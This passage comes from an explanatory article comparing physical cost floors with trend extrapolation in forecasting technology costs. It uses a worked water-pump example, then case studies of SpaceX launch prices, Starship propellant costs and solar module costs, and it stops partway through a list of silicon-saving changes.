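# Physical cost floors and trend extrapolation in forecasting the cost of technology

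## Two ways to forecast what a technology will cost

Technology cost forecasting estimates what a product such as a solar panel, a battery or a computer chip will cost in future years. Governments and companies use these estimates to decide what to build and when to buy. Energy planners depend on them heavily because most of their models select the cheapest mix of technologies that meets a climate target. Changing a cost assumption therefore changes the mix, as Gambhir, Green and colleagues point out in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (2021).

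One common method is to add up the cost of the materials, energy or other physical inputs that a product cannot do without, and treat the sum, called the physical cost floor, as the lowest the product's cost can go. The other common method, trend extrapolation, is to take the rate at which a cost has changed in the past and project it forward. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says this method assumes that the future is a logical extension of the past, and warns that it becomes less reliable if the forces behind the old trend change. Forecasters also ask experts, who may well have one of these two calculations in mind when they answer.

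### Building a floor

A hypothetical small electric water pump sells for $94. Its maker needs steel for the housing, copper for the motor windings and plastic for the moving parts. The pump's cost floor is the sum of each material's quantity multiplied by its market price.

| Input | Quantity | Price per kg | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1.2 kg | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Copper | 0.3 kg | $9.00 | $2.70 |
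| Plastic | 0.5 kg | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| Floor | | | $4.70 |

The pump sells for 20 times the cost of its raw materials, so its price-to-materials ratio is 20. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, calls a similar ratio the "idiot index".

Both the quantities and the prices in the table can change. The floor rises to $7.40 if copper doubles in price, and drops if engineers find a way to thin the housing. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024), a study of a possible rival to the lithium-ion battery, models the two columns separately. In its model, the price of each battery component falls with experience towards the price of the minerals in it, while the kilograms needed per kilowatt-hour fall over time towards an engineering limit. In artificial intelligence, the equivalent of the quantity column is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a method needs to reach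 a given level of performance.

A floor is much smaller than a bottom-up estimate, which forecasts the whole cost of making something. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, calls this procedure "engineering build-up". In GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods*, the estimator works through a detailed parts list with the engineers and adds labour hours, overhead and a fee. Suppose the pump's parts cost $22 as the maker buys them, with the steel already stamped and the copper already wound. Assembly takes 0.8 hours at $30 an hour, or $24. Machine wear comes to $10 and overhead to $14. The pump then costs $70 to make, before profit, and the $22 for parts includes the $4.70 floor.

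People do confuse bottom-up estimates with physical cost floors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is There a Floor for Lithium-ion Battery Production Costs?* (2016) presents an analysis by Rebecca Ciez and Jay Whitacre, who counted manufacturing expenses as well as materials. Their result is a bottom-up estimate, and a better factory can produce batteries for less even if the price of lithium stays the same. Gambhir and colleagues note that forecasters cannot use the bottom-up method alone to predict how the cost of each component will change, and that it can lead them to focus on the current design and overlook more radical ones.

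The pump's cost is the $70 its maker spends, and its price is the $94 the buyer pays. A price war could cut the price by 20 percent, to $75, with no improvement in the product or the factory. GAO also describes suppliers who sell their first units at a loss and count on later savings to make up the difference. Most public data are prices, since companies keep their costs private, so a chart of "falling costs" may partly show changing profit margins. Whether a figure is a cost or a price also depends on one's place in the supply chain. Hsieh, Pan and colleagues note in *Learning only buys you so much* (2019) that the price of a battery pack is a cost to the carmaker who buys it.

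### Extending a trend

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers later turned this into a statement about cost that they could apply to any technology, a step that *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) spells out. In its general form, Moore's law is the rule that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

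C(t) = C₀ · exp(−mt)

Here C₀ is the cost today, t is the number of years from now and m is the rate of decline. If the pump costs $70 today and m is 0.10, it will cost 70 × exp(−1), or $25.75, after ten years. The cost falls by 9.5 percent a year rather than 10 because the formula compounds continuously. In this formula, cost changes only with time, not with research budgets or sales.

Wright's law replaces the calendar with a count of units. Theodore Wright published a study of aeroplane manufacturing in 1936, and the rule that grew out of it, which many authors call the experience curve, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

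C(x) = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−b)

Cumulative production, x, is everything made so far, and x₀ is its value today. When cumulative production doubles, so that x = 2x₀, the formula gives a cost of 2^(−b) times today's. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). An exponent b of 0.322 gives a learning rate of 20 percent. Some authors quote the remaining 80 percent instead and call it the progress ratio. In GAO's example, the first unit takes 1,000 hours to make and the second takes 900, so the learning rate is 10 percent.

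Suppose the pump maker has built 10,000 pumps and the learning rate is 20 percent. When the total reaches 80,000, cumulative production will have doubled three times and the cost per pump will have fallen from $70 to $70 × 0.8³, or $35.84. That could take three years in a boom or thirty in a slump. Forecasting the cost in a particular year with Wright's law therefore also requires a production forecast, which could itself be wrong.

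When cumulative output grows at a steady rate, the two laws give the same forecast. If the pump maker's cumulative output grows by about 36 percent a year, a 20 percent learning rate produces the same 9.5 percent yearly fall in cost. Sahal derived the general result, and *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested it on 62 technologies. The two laws were nearly equal in accuracy because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

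Moore's law and Wright's law suit different questions. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, consider Moore's law more convenient for forecasting the cost in a given year under business as usual. Wright's law is the one to use for policy questions, such as how a subsidy for more production would affect the cost. But this works only if production causes the cost to fall, and the causation may also run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more units.

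The forecast also depends on which units are counted. Suppose pump makers worldwide have built a million pumps, and experience passes freely between them. The same 70,000 extra pumps then raise the relevant total by only 7 percent, and at the same learning rate the cost falls to about $68.50 instead of $35.84. *The structure of technological learning* reports a similar effect for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. With the learning rate held fixed, different defensible assumptions about how learning spreads between regions, designs and components gave materially different forecasts. I would not trust a quoted learning rate without knowing which units it is based on.

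*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright looked only at improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. GAO still advises estimators to extrapolate only where the design or the process has changed little. People who forecast whole technologies do not follow that restriction. A cost curve for a watt of solar capacity, or for a transistor, covers many successive designs, and each new design can require different materials.

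### How low, how fast, and whether at all

A cost forecast can predict how low a cost can go, how fast it will fall, and whether it will fall at all. A floor gives only the lowest possible cost. The pump's floor is $4.70 whether the price gets close to it in five years, in a century or never, because the calculation doesn't include time.

The trend formulas estimate how fast a cost will fall but set no lower limit on it. Under Moore's law with a rate of 0.10, the pump's predicted cost drops below $4.70 after 27 years and keeps falling towards zero.

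Forecasters can easily overlook the question of whether a cost will fall at all, because the famous examples are all technologies that got cheaper. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three energy technologies. The price of coal varied by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive. The price of solar modules fell by about 10 percent a year from 1980. Extrapolation predicts that a cost will continue its past trend, and if the cost has been rising, the rate of decline, m, is negative. A product with no price history has no trend to extrapolate, so a physical cost floor may be one of the few numbers a forecaster has.

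### A floor as a target and as a limit

Some forecasters use a floor as a target. If the price is 50 times the cost of the materials, they argue, it can fall a long way. Musk reasoned like this about rockets, whose materials he put at about 2 percent of the price. But plenty of products sell for many times the cost of their materials year after year, so a large gap doesn't show that the price will fall. For the pump, $89.30 of the price goes to machines, overhead, profit, and the work of shaping and assembling the parts. The forecaster still has to explain which of those will shrink and who will shrink them.

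Other forecasters argue that the trend must stop at a floor. Hsieh and colleagues make this case for batteries. They write that an ordinary learning curve implies that costs can fall forever. When they extended some published battery curves, the forecasts dropped below the cost of the materials inside the battery.

A forecaster who uses a cost floor as a limit needs a far more accurate figure than one who uses it as a target. Suppose an engineer replaces the pump's copper windings with 0.2 kg of aluminium at $2.50 a kilogram, which lowers the floor from $4.70 to $2.50. The old floor still works as a target, because the pump's price was far above both figures, but a forecast that the price could never fall below $4.70 would be wrong by almost half.

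The $4.70 was a design-specific floor, calculated for a single design or chemistry, and a different design can go below it. This is especially true of batteries. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* identifies the many possible combinations of electrode materials and electrolytes as a source of further savings, and Hsieh and colleagues say that a new chemistry would lower their floor.

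A design-independent floor follows from physical law and applies to every way of doing a task. Raising 1,000 litres of water by 10 metres takes at least 0.027 kilowatt-hours of energy, whatever pump is used. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, that energy costs 0.4 cents. Cheaper electricity would lower the cost, although no invention will lower the minimum energy. Such floors are reliable, but they are often so far below current costs that they constrain a forecast very little.

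Forecasting models also contain assumed floors, which are minimum costs that modelers set to keep a cost curve from falling to zero. Some modelers derive the floor from physical inputs, as the sodium-ion study does with mineral prices, while others choose a figure that seems reasonable. Both kinds of floor work the same way in the model, so a reader has to look up where the number came from to tell them apart.

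### What counts as a better forecast

Showing that one method beats another requires recording forecasts from both beforehand, for the same quantity and adjusted for inflation, then comparing their errors at a stated date. Few long-range forecasts meet these conditions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and forecasters seldom put a number on their confidence. Most also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, such as an extrapolation of the earlier trend. For costs, that baseline is usually easy to construct, and a forecast based on a physical cost floor ought to beat it.

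"The same quantity" rules out comparing a forecast for solar modules with the price of a complete installation, because the prices of the other parts have fallen more slowly in recent years. Inflation can also make a large difference. If general prices rise by 3 percent a year and the pump still sells for $94 after a decade, its real price has fallen by 26 percent.

Since few people recorded proper forecasts in advance, researchers rely on backtests, in which they make forecasts from past data only and compare them with what happened. Nagy and colleagues fitted each law to the data before a chosen year, forecast the later years, and repeated this for every possible starting year. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* applies the same idea to six energy technologies, comparing forecasts with observed costs in 2019. Backtesting is slightly easier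 than real forecasting. When Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law, they used the true figures for later production, which nobody would have had at the time.

Nagy and colleagues score each forecast by the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast. This measures error as a ratio, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as badly as a forecast of half. Suppose the pump costs $20 to make after ten years, in today's money. The Moore's law forecast of $25.75 was too high by a factor of 1.29. A forecast that the cost would fall to twice that of the materials by then, or $9.40, was too low by a factor of 2.13, so the Moore's law forecast had the smaller error.

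To turn a physical cost floor into a forecast that can be compared with a trend extrapolation, a forecaster must add a date and say what multiple of the floor the cost will have reached by then. The claim that a cost "can fall a long way" fits almost any outcome. The floor itself is easier to test, because a single product that a maker can sustainably produce for less would refute it at any time. A low price alone would not refute it, since the seller may be taking a loss.

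## Rocket launch: materials and fuel as a small share of the price

In early 2002 Elon Musk wanted to land a small greenhouse on Mars. Musk said in *Opportunities in Space* (2003), a recorded talk from Stanford eCorner, that the mission needed $15 to $20 million, while the cheapest suitable American rocket, Boeing's Delta II, cost about $50 million. He made three trips to Moscow to buy a refurbished missile, returned without one, and founded SpaceX in 2002.

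### The 2 percent estimate

In an interview with Anderson (2012) for *Wired*, Musk said a rocket is made of aerospace-grade aluminium, plus some titanium, copper and carbon fibre. At commodity prices, he said, these materials came to about 2 percent of a rocket's usual price, against perhaps 20 to 25 percent for a Tesla car. Isegoria's *Rockets had an extremely high idiot index* (2024) reprints a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that also counts fuel. Isaacson puts the ratio of a rocket's price to the cost of its materials and fuel at fifty or more, and says Musk named this ratio the "idiot index".

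In 2013 Musk put the materials for Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, at no more than 2 percent of a total cost of about $60 million, and its fuel at 0.3 percent, as de Selding reported in *SpaceX Chief Says Reusable First Stage Will Slash Launch Costs* (2013). That is at most $1.2 million for materials and about $180,000 for fuel. NASA lists the weight of the two stages as 45,586 pounds, or 20.7 tonnes, so $1.2 million would cover materials averaging $58 a kilogram. If the whole rocket were ordinary aluminium at $5 a kilogram, the metal would cost only about $103,000. Two percent therefore leaves plenty of room for expensive alloys and carbon fibre, and looks sound as an upper limit.

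Whether Musk used it as a forecast in 2002 is harder to establish. In 2003 he instead attributed SpaceX's low prices to "hundreds of small innovations" (Stanford eCorner, *Reducing Company Costs*, 2003) and to low overhead and simple design (Stanford eCorner, *Decreasing Costs in Space Travel*, 2003). Sam Dinkin came close to the materials argument before any Falcon had flown, writing in *Backgrounder* that daily launches, reuse and mass production might bring the cost down to a little more than that of "the aluminum and the fuel". Musk's own version was in print by late 2011, the year after Falcon 9 reached orbit. He told Smithsonian, for *Is SpaceX Changing the Rocket Equation?*, that the lowest possible cost of anything is the spot value of its materials, but he gave no percentage.

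So the 2 percent figure is a believable recollection, but it had no date attached. SpaceX did make forecasts in 2003 that can be checked. SpaceNews' *The Six Million Dollar Man* (2003) lists a projected development cost of $100 million for the first rocket, Falcon 1, and a first launch by the end of that year. The company spent about $90 million, so the cost forecast was good. The launch forecast was wrong by more than two years, since Falcon 1 first flew in 2006. It reached orbit only in September 2008, after three failures.

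Musk first applied the 2 percent figure to other companies' rockets, but by 2013 he was applying it to Falcon 9, which sold for far less than its American rivals. Anyone who used the figure to estimate how far prices could still fall would have got a factor of 50 both before and after SpaceX's first large savings.

### What extending the trend would have predicted

Trend extrapolation gave no clear answer in 2002 because the result depended so much on the starting year. A chart by Harry Jones, reproduced in faustusnotes' *How much do SpaceX rocket launches really cost?* (2022), shows launch prices falling from the first small rockets of the 1950s to the Moon rocket Saturn V, rising with the Space Shuttle, and falling again with Falcon. Musk complained in 2003 that space technology had stagnated for three decades while computers improved enormously. In SNS's *On to Mars*, a conversation from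 May 2003, he used a figure of $10,000 a pound, or $22,000 a kilogram. The average before Falcon 9 was about $18,500 a kilogram, according to NASA data cited in SpaceX's stock-market filing and shown in *SpaceX S-1 Chart Pack*.

A forecaster whose data started in 1970 would have seen little decline and predicted roughly $18,500 a kilogram again for 2011. By then SpaceX was advertising Falcon 9 at an average of $57 million for up to 23,000 pounds, or $5,460 a kilogram. The forecast would have been too high by a factor of 3.4.

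A forecaster who extrapolated from NASA's own launch bills would have got the direction wrong, predicting further increases just as SpaceX entered the market. NASA paid an average of $103 million a launch in the 1990s, when Boeing and Lockheed Martin sold rockets separately, and about $205 million after the two merged their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA). Space Explored's *SpaceX's market dominance has failed to save NASA money* (2025) reports these figures, which come from Ars Technica.

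Defenders of extrapolation can reply that Falcon 9's price lay close to the long-run trend, if the trend starts with the first satellites. If we assume that launch cost a round $1 million a kilogram in 1957 and $18,500 in 2000, the price fell by an average of 9.3 percent a year, continuously compounded. Extending that decline gives $6,700 for 2011, which is 1.2 times the advertised price and much closer than the flat forecast.

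The same method does badly at other dates. If the price had reached $18,500 by 1970, a forecaster that year would have measured a decline of 31 percent a year and predicted a launch price of about $2 a kilogram for 2000. The line that fits 2011 gives $1,660 for 2026, about half of what SpaceX now charges. Falcon 9's price was near the long-run line when the rocket arrived, but the line had been wrong for thirty years before that, and nobody in 2002 had a good reason to trust it over the flat trend.

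### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

NASA uses a more elaborate method of extrapolation, the NASA-Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM), which estimates the cost of a new vehicle from its weight, its technical features and the record of earlier projects. In late 2010, after the first Falcon 9 had flown, NASA's analysts used the model to estimate what the rocket would have cost to develop. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives the results in 2010 dollars. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever the work costs plus a fee, while under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for any overrun.

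| Estimate | Total | Multiple of SpaceX's spending |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, NASA's usual approach | $3,977 million | 10.2 |
| First estimate, commercial approach | $1,695 million | 4.3 |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus | $1,383 million | 3.5 |
| Revised estimate, fixed price | $443 million | 1.1 |
| SpaceX's spending, including Falcon 1 | $390 million | 1.0 |

Zapata reports in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* that NASA verified SpaceX's spending. He still uses NASA's first estimate, that the usual approach would have cost ten times what SpaceX spent, but the revised estimate of 3.5 times is fairer. Between the two estimates, NASA staff visited the factory and found that the first set of inputs had listed structural weight under electronics and allowed too little for hardware carried over from Falcon 1.

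The fixed-price estimate leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and contingency, which make up $483 million of the $939 million gap between the two revised figures. The rest of the gap comes from assumptions about oversight, stable requirements, the team's efficiency and the layers of management. The analysts also knew what SpaceX had reported spending, so the closeness of their $443 million estimate is not evidence that the model could have predicted that spending.

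Still, the rocket's weight and the cost of its metal are the same in both revised estimates, which is good support for Musk's belief that most of a rocket's price came from how companies organised the work. But the materials calculation could not have shown which part of the organisation to change. SpaceX told NASA that every dollar it sent to a subcontractor really cost it $3 to $5, because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit. By 2011, SpaceX was making about 80 percent of its components itself.

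The low floor influenced what SpaceX's engineers aimed for. Tom Mueller, who led engine development, told Smithsonian that he had expected to build an engine for a third of what his former employer would have predicted. Musk asked for a tenth, which Mueller thought was "kind of crazy", but Mueller later said they had ended up closer to Musk's number.

### Prices and costs since Falcon 1

| Rocket | Price | Maximum payload | Price per kg |
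|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1, as announced in 2003 | $6 million | 450 kg | $13,300 |
| Falcon 9, 2011 | $57 million | 10.4 tonnes | $5,460 |
| Falcon 9, 2026 | $74 million | 23 tonnes | $3,220 |
| Falcon Heavy, 2026 | over $150 million | 64 tonnes | over $2,340 |

The prices in the table are in nominal dollars. The 2026 payloads come from SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, and the 2026 prices come from *SpaceX Files for the Largest IPO*. Many charts show lower figures, $2,700 per kilogram for Falcon 9 and $1,400 for Falcon Heavy. The Falcon Heavy figure implies a launch price of about $90 million, well below the current one.

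Falcon 9's price per kilogram has fallen since 2011 mostly because the rocket can carry more. The price of a launch rose by 30 percent, somewhat less than general inflation, while the maximum payload more than doubled. A customer who needs a whole rocket for a small satellite has gained very little from the larger payload.

A 50-fold fall from the old average of $18,500 a kilogram would have brought the price to $370. In 2026, about 24 years after Musk made his calculation, Falcon 9's list price per kilogram is lower than that average by a factor of 5.7. This amounts to 2.5 halvings, while a 50-fold fall requires 5.6.

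SpaceX's own cost has fallen further, largely because it lands and reuses the first stage. One booster had flown 34 times by March 2026. *SpaceX Files for the Largest IPO*, a newsletter article, estimates that refurbishment costs roughly $250,000 a flight and that one more launch costs under $28 million. If these estimates are right, launching a full Falcon 9 costs SpaceX about $1,220 a kilogram before any share of fixed costs, a fifteenth of the old average.

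Few rockets fly full, though. SpaceX carried 2,213 tonnes to orbit on 165 Falcon launches in 2025, an average of 13.4 tonnes per launch. At $28 million a launch, that comes to about $2,090 per kilogram carried.

The savings have not reached all buyers equally. NASA paid SpaceX an average of $106 million a launch over the last decade, about half of ULA's average and slightly more than it had paid in the 1990s. Its future Falcon 9 launches will average $103 million, according to the Ars Technica article quoted in *Reusable rockets are here, so why is NASA paying more*. Zapata notes that NASA pays more than a private customer for the same rocket, so NASA's prices are the least favourable measure of the savings. These prices are also per launch rather than per kilogram, and Falcon 9 can lift much more than a Delta II.

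Competition lowered prices for a while. Fortune (2017) reported that ULA, under pressure from SpaceX, had announced it would cut Atlas V prices by a third. But ULA has since retired or sold out its older rockets, and its new one, Vulcan, has been slow to get going, so SpaceX has been NASA's only bidder in recent years. A supplier without rivals has little reason to lower its prices when its costs fall.

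SpaceX itself benefits most. About three-quarters of its 2025 Falcon launches carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service. According to Live in the Future, the company records no launch revenue for these flights and adds their cost to the value of the satellites. Dividing launch revenue by all launches therefore gives $24 million per launch, which is not a price any customer pays.

### Reuse and the Space Shuttle

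The materials floor applies to a disposable rocket. Musk was already aiming below it when he told Marketplace (2011) that launch costs had to fall by at least a factor of a hundred. If materials are 2 percent of the price, the cost of launching a disposable rocket can fall by at most a factor of fifty, even with free labour. A rocket that flies a hundred times spreads the cost of its materials over a hundred launches, so the floor for a fully reusable rocket is mainly the cost of propellant. The 2 percent figure is therefore a design-specific floor, and a reusable design can go below it.

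The Space Shuttle had tried reusing hardware before Falcon. In 1972 NASA estimated that a flight would cost about $10 million, assuming dozens of flights a year, but the Shuttle flew only 135 times in thirty years. Fuel was a tiny part of its cost and the most expensive hardware came back, so a forecaster adding up materials and fuel would have been as hopeful about the Shuttle as about Falcon. However, its engines were the highest-performance ones ever flown, technicians spent thousands of hours refurbishing the vehicle between flights, and the large organisation that maintained it had to be paid however seldom it flew.

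Zapata puts the Shuttle's cost at about $272,000 per kilogram of cargo delivered to the International Space Station. The two companies that took over the job charged NASA between $89,000 and $135,000 on the same measure. These figures include the cargo spacecraft, so they are far higher than the price of reaching orbit.

A floor calculation leaves out the labour of getting a vehicle ready to fly again, and that labour accounts for the difference in cost between the Shuttle and Falcon 9. Cheap inputs did not make nuclear power cheap either.

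### The propellant floor for Starship

Starship is SpaceX's attempt at a fully reusable rocket. It burns methane, the main component of natural gas, with liquid oxygen. The calculation below assumes a payload of 100 tonnes, natural gas at $3 per thousand cubic feet, and oxygen at 10 cents a kilogram.

| Propellant | Quantity, both stages | Price per kg | Cost per launch | Cost per kg of payload |
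|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 1,030 tonnes | $0.156 | $160,000 | $1.60 |
| Liquid oxygen | 3,870 tonnes | $0.10 | $387,000 | $3.87 |
| Total | 4,900 tonnes | | $547,000 | $5.47 |

Oxygen accounts for most of the cost, so even free natural gas would lower the floor by less than a third. The assumed prices are favourable, since rockets need purified, liquefied methane. Starship's propellant currently costs an estimated $1 to $2 million a launch, or $10 to $20 per kilogram of payload.

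This is still a floor for one design. The floor for any design is the cost of the energy a kilogram must gain to reach low orbit, which is about 9 kilowatt-hours, or $1.35 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. No rocket comes near that floor, because most of the propellant goes into lifting other propellant.

### Multiplying fuel by a typical ratio

A sceptic can forecast launch prices by multiplying the propellant floor by the ratio of total cost to fuel cost in a comparable industry. Fuel makes up 15 to 25 percent of the cost of passenger air travel, so the total is roughly four to six times the fuel cost. Rockets are harder to build and reuse than aircraft, so even a ratio of 10 seems optimistic for them. Multiplying the $5.47 floor by 10 gives $55 a kilogram. Using what SpaceX seems to pay for propellant today gives $100 to $200. On this reasoning, $100 a kilogram is about the lowest price that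 chemical rockets will reach.

Nearly all the uncertainty in this forecast comes from the ratio of total cost to fuel cost. Falcon 9's total cost was about 330 times its fuel cost in 2013, on Musk's figures. A ratio of 10 would have predicted a $1.8 million launch. Starship's present ratio is around 100, and SpaceX's goal of a $10 million launch would bring it down to between 5 and 10. An airline's ratio describes a business that flies each aircraft several times a day for decades, so applying it to Starship assumes that SpaceX will achieve rapid reuse, which is the main thing a forecaster would like to know.

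The low Starship targets assume a $90 million vehicle that flies 100 times, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*. With a 100-tonne payload, the vehicle then costs $0.9 million a flight, or $9 a kilogram. If it flies only 20 times, it costs $45 a kilogram. Propellant adds $15, for a total of $60. That leaves $40 a kilogram, or $4 million a launch, for refurbishment, the launch site and staff before the total reaches $100. This budget is tight but hard to call impossible, since Falcon boosters have already flown 34 times. The case is weaker for the upper stage, because it returns from orbit much faster than a booster does, and Falcon 9 still discards its upper stage.

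SpaceX's targets vary a great deal, and the sceptic disagrees with only some of them:

- The stock-market filing claims a reduction of more than 99 percent from historical launch costs, which implies about $185 a kilogram. This is inside the sceptic's range.
- The usual public target is $10 to $100.
- Musk has also spoken of $10, as Wccftech's *Elon Musk Reiterates Insanely Low Starship Launch Costs Of $10/kg* reports. With a 100-tonne payload, the vehicle's $9 and the propellant floor of $5.47 already exceed this, before anyone on the ground has been paid. It would take a larger payload or many more than 100 flights per vehicle.

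These targets are for SpaceX's own launch costs, as New Space Economy points out, and the company has not promised them to customers as prices. A Falcon 9 launch sells for about 2.6 times its estimated marginal cost. With the same markup, a Starship flight that cost SpaceX $60 to $100 a kilogram would sell for roughly $160 to $260 a kilogram. A figure of $100 is therefore much more doubtful as a forecast of price than as a forecast of cost.

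Development spending also adds to the price, beyond materials and fuel. SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship, and recovering that sum over 1,000 full launches would add $150 to the price of each kilogram. In its June 2026 filing, the company said it expected Starship to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year.

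## Solar panels: assumed minimum costs that the market went below

Factories make a solar panel, or module, by purifying silicon, sawing it into thin wafers, turning the wafers into cells and sealing the cells behind glass. A working solar system also needs an inverter, a mounting frame, wiring and labour. Makers quote a module's price per watt of output in full sunlight.

Musk used a cost floor as a target for rockets, but energy modellers used floors to stop the projected cost of solar systems from falling too far. The market has since gone below most of those floors.

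### What the models projected

Much advice on climate policy comes from integrated assessment models, which are large simulations of the economy and the energy system. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams with actual costs. On average, the teams projected that the cost of a solar system would fall by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020. All the projections were below 6 percent a year, while the actual fall was 15 percent a year.

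These differences compound. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 if costs had fallen at the average projected rate, and $54 if they had fallen 6 percent a year. Costs actually fell 15 percent a year, which brought the price down to $20.

The teams call these numbers projections because each one depends on an assumed climate policy, and the 2,905 include scenarios with weak policies and few new panels. That is a fair defense of the low average but not of the maximum, since no team projected as much as 6 percent under any policy. The teams reported these results in 2014, with 2010 as the starting year. By 2014, the cost of the average system had already fallen to about the lowest level projected for 2020.

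### Which floors failed, and when

Way and colleagues also list 22 assumed floors that modellers published between 1997 and 2020. The table shows about half of them, in 2020 dollars per kilowatt, with the year by which the world average cost had fallen below each.

| Model | Published | Floor | Average cost below it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESSAGE | 1997 | $1,784 | 2016 |
| ERIS | 1999 | $757 | 2024 |
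| POLES | 2000 | $2,498 | 2014 |
| MERGE-ETL | 2005 | $1,465 | 2017 |
| TIMES-G5 | 2009 | $3,123 | 2012 |
| IMACLIM | 2012 | $1,274 | 2018 |
| POLES, higher value | 2014 | $2,626 | Publication |
| REMIND | 2015 | $656 | 2024 |
| WITCH | 2016 | $525 | Not yet |
| GCAM | 2017 | $1,995 | Publication |
| REMIND | 2020 | $491 | Not yet |

Two of the assumed minimum costs were already above actual costs when they were published. GCAM's was 39 percent above the average cost of a system that year.

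By 2020 the average cost was $883, below 10 of the 22 floors. The International Renewable Energy Agency, IRENA (2025), puts the 2024 average at $691, or about $575 in 2020 dollars, which is below 17 of the floors. The other five all date from 2016 or later, when modellers had already seen most of the fall in cost. If systems became another 9 percent cheaper, the average would go below the highest of these five.

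The cheapest 5 percent of systems cost $572 or less in 2020, so some systems were being built for less than 17 of the 22 assumed minimums four years before the world average fell that low. One could object that a floor for the world average should be judged against the world average, and that 2024 is a long time after 1999, but these floors had no time limit.

### Where the floors came from

Way and colleagues write, "We know of no empirical evidence supporting floor costs." In their supplement, they report searching the modelling papers for the source of the floors and finding little explanation. They suspect that most came from the modellers' own judgement, as one team said openly in 2000. The floors also tended to drop from one version of a model to the next. REMIND's fell from $853 in 2011 to $656 in 2015 and $491 in 2017, again with little explanation.

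Modellers wanted a cost floor mostly for technical reasons. Many of these models calculate the cheapest energy mix with perfect knowledge of the future. If building panels makes panels cheaper without limit, the result includes an implausible number of panels built early on to reduce later costs. The feedback can also produce several "best" answers, which are hard for the software to choose between. A floor suppresses both problems. Way and colleagues remark that a floor might be the only way to stop solar from taking over the whole simulated energy system.

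Some modellers instead justified a minimum cost by saying that learning slows down as a technology matures. Way and colleagues see no obvious sign of this in a database of more than 100 technologies. A few teams said that the cost of a particular component, such as the power conditioner in a solar system, could not fall. But power conditioners resemble inverters, which, like the panels, have become cheaper with experience.

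The supplement accepts one kind of cost floor as possibly defensible, for fuel made from crops. Farmers will grow food on the same land instead if energy prices drop too low.

Way and colleagues think that floors and limits on growth were "likely an important reason" for the modellers' error. A floor affects a projection long before the cost reaches it, because modellers usually apply the learning rate only to the part of the cost above the floor. Suppose a system costs $4,500 per kilowatt, the learning rate is 20 percent and cumulative production doubles four times, which is roughly what happened in the 2010s. Without a floor, Wright's law gives $1,843. A floor of $850 raises the forecast to $2,345, even though both figures are well above the floor.

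A floor of that size adds about $500. The average projection implies a cost of about $3,450 in 2020, which is higher than every floor on the list. Floors can't fully explain this, so the teams must also have assumed that the world would build far fewer panels than it did, or that each doubling would save less.

### Materials floors would have failed too

Most of these floors were modelling constraints, so the market going below them is weak evidence about physical cost floors. A fairer test is to add up the cost of a module's materials at some past date and check whether later modules cost less than that total.

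*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives the figures for such a test in 2015 dollars per watt. It splits the cost of making a module into silicon, other materials, and factory costs such as labour, electricity and equipment.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | $10.88 | $0.56 | $0.14 |
| Other materials | $9.17 | $1.19 | $0.56 |
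| Factory costs | $9.01 | $2.33 | $0.38 |
| Total | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Total divided by materials | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

In 1980 materials accounted for $20.05 of a module's $29.07 cost. A forecaster who treated the materials cost as a floor would have concluded that modules could get at most 31 percent cheaper, even with free labour and factories. By 2012 a finished module cost $1.08, about 5 percent of that supposed minimum. This was also less than the 2001 materials cost of $1.75.

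Nobody seems to have made this forecast in 1980. The early figures are rough because the split between materials and factory costs for that year comes from a single source, but even a large error in the split would not account for a floor that was too high by a factor of 19.

The ratio of total cost to materials cost was also a poor guide to how far costs would fall. It was 1.4 for solar modules in 1980 and about 50 for rockets when Musk made his estimate, which suggested that rockets had a lot of room to get cheaper and solar modules had almost no room. Modules then became 27 times cheaper in 32 years, while the price per kilogram of a Falcon 9 launch is lower than the old average by a factor of less than 6.

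What went wrong was that most of the cost reduction came from the materials themselves. They account for $19.35 of the $27.99 fall in module cost between 1980 and 2012, or 69 percent. Take silicon. A module in 1980 used about 86 grams of it per watt, and by 2012 the figure was under 6 grams, a 15-fold reduction that is the product of four changes:

- Wafers went from 500 to 180 micrometres thick, a factor of 2.8.
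- The share of the silicon that ended up in a wafer, and not as sawdust or scrap, rose from 20 to 45 percent, a factor of 2.25.
- Module efficiency, the share of sunlight converted to electricity, rose from 8 to 15.2 percent, a factor of 1.9.
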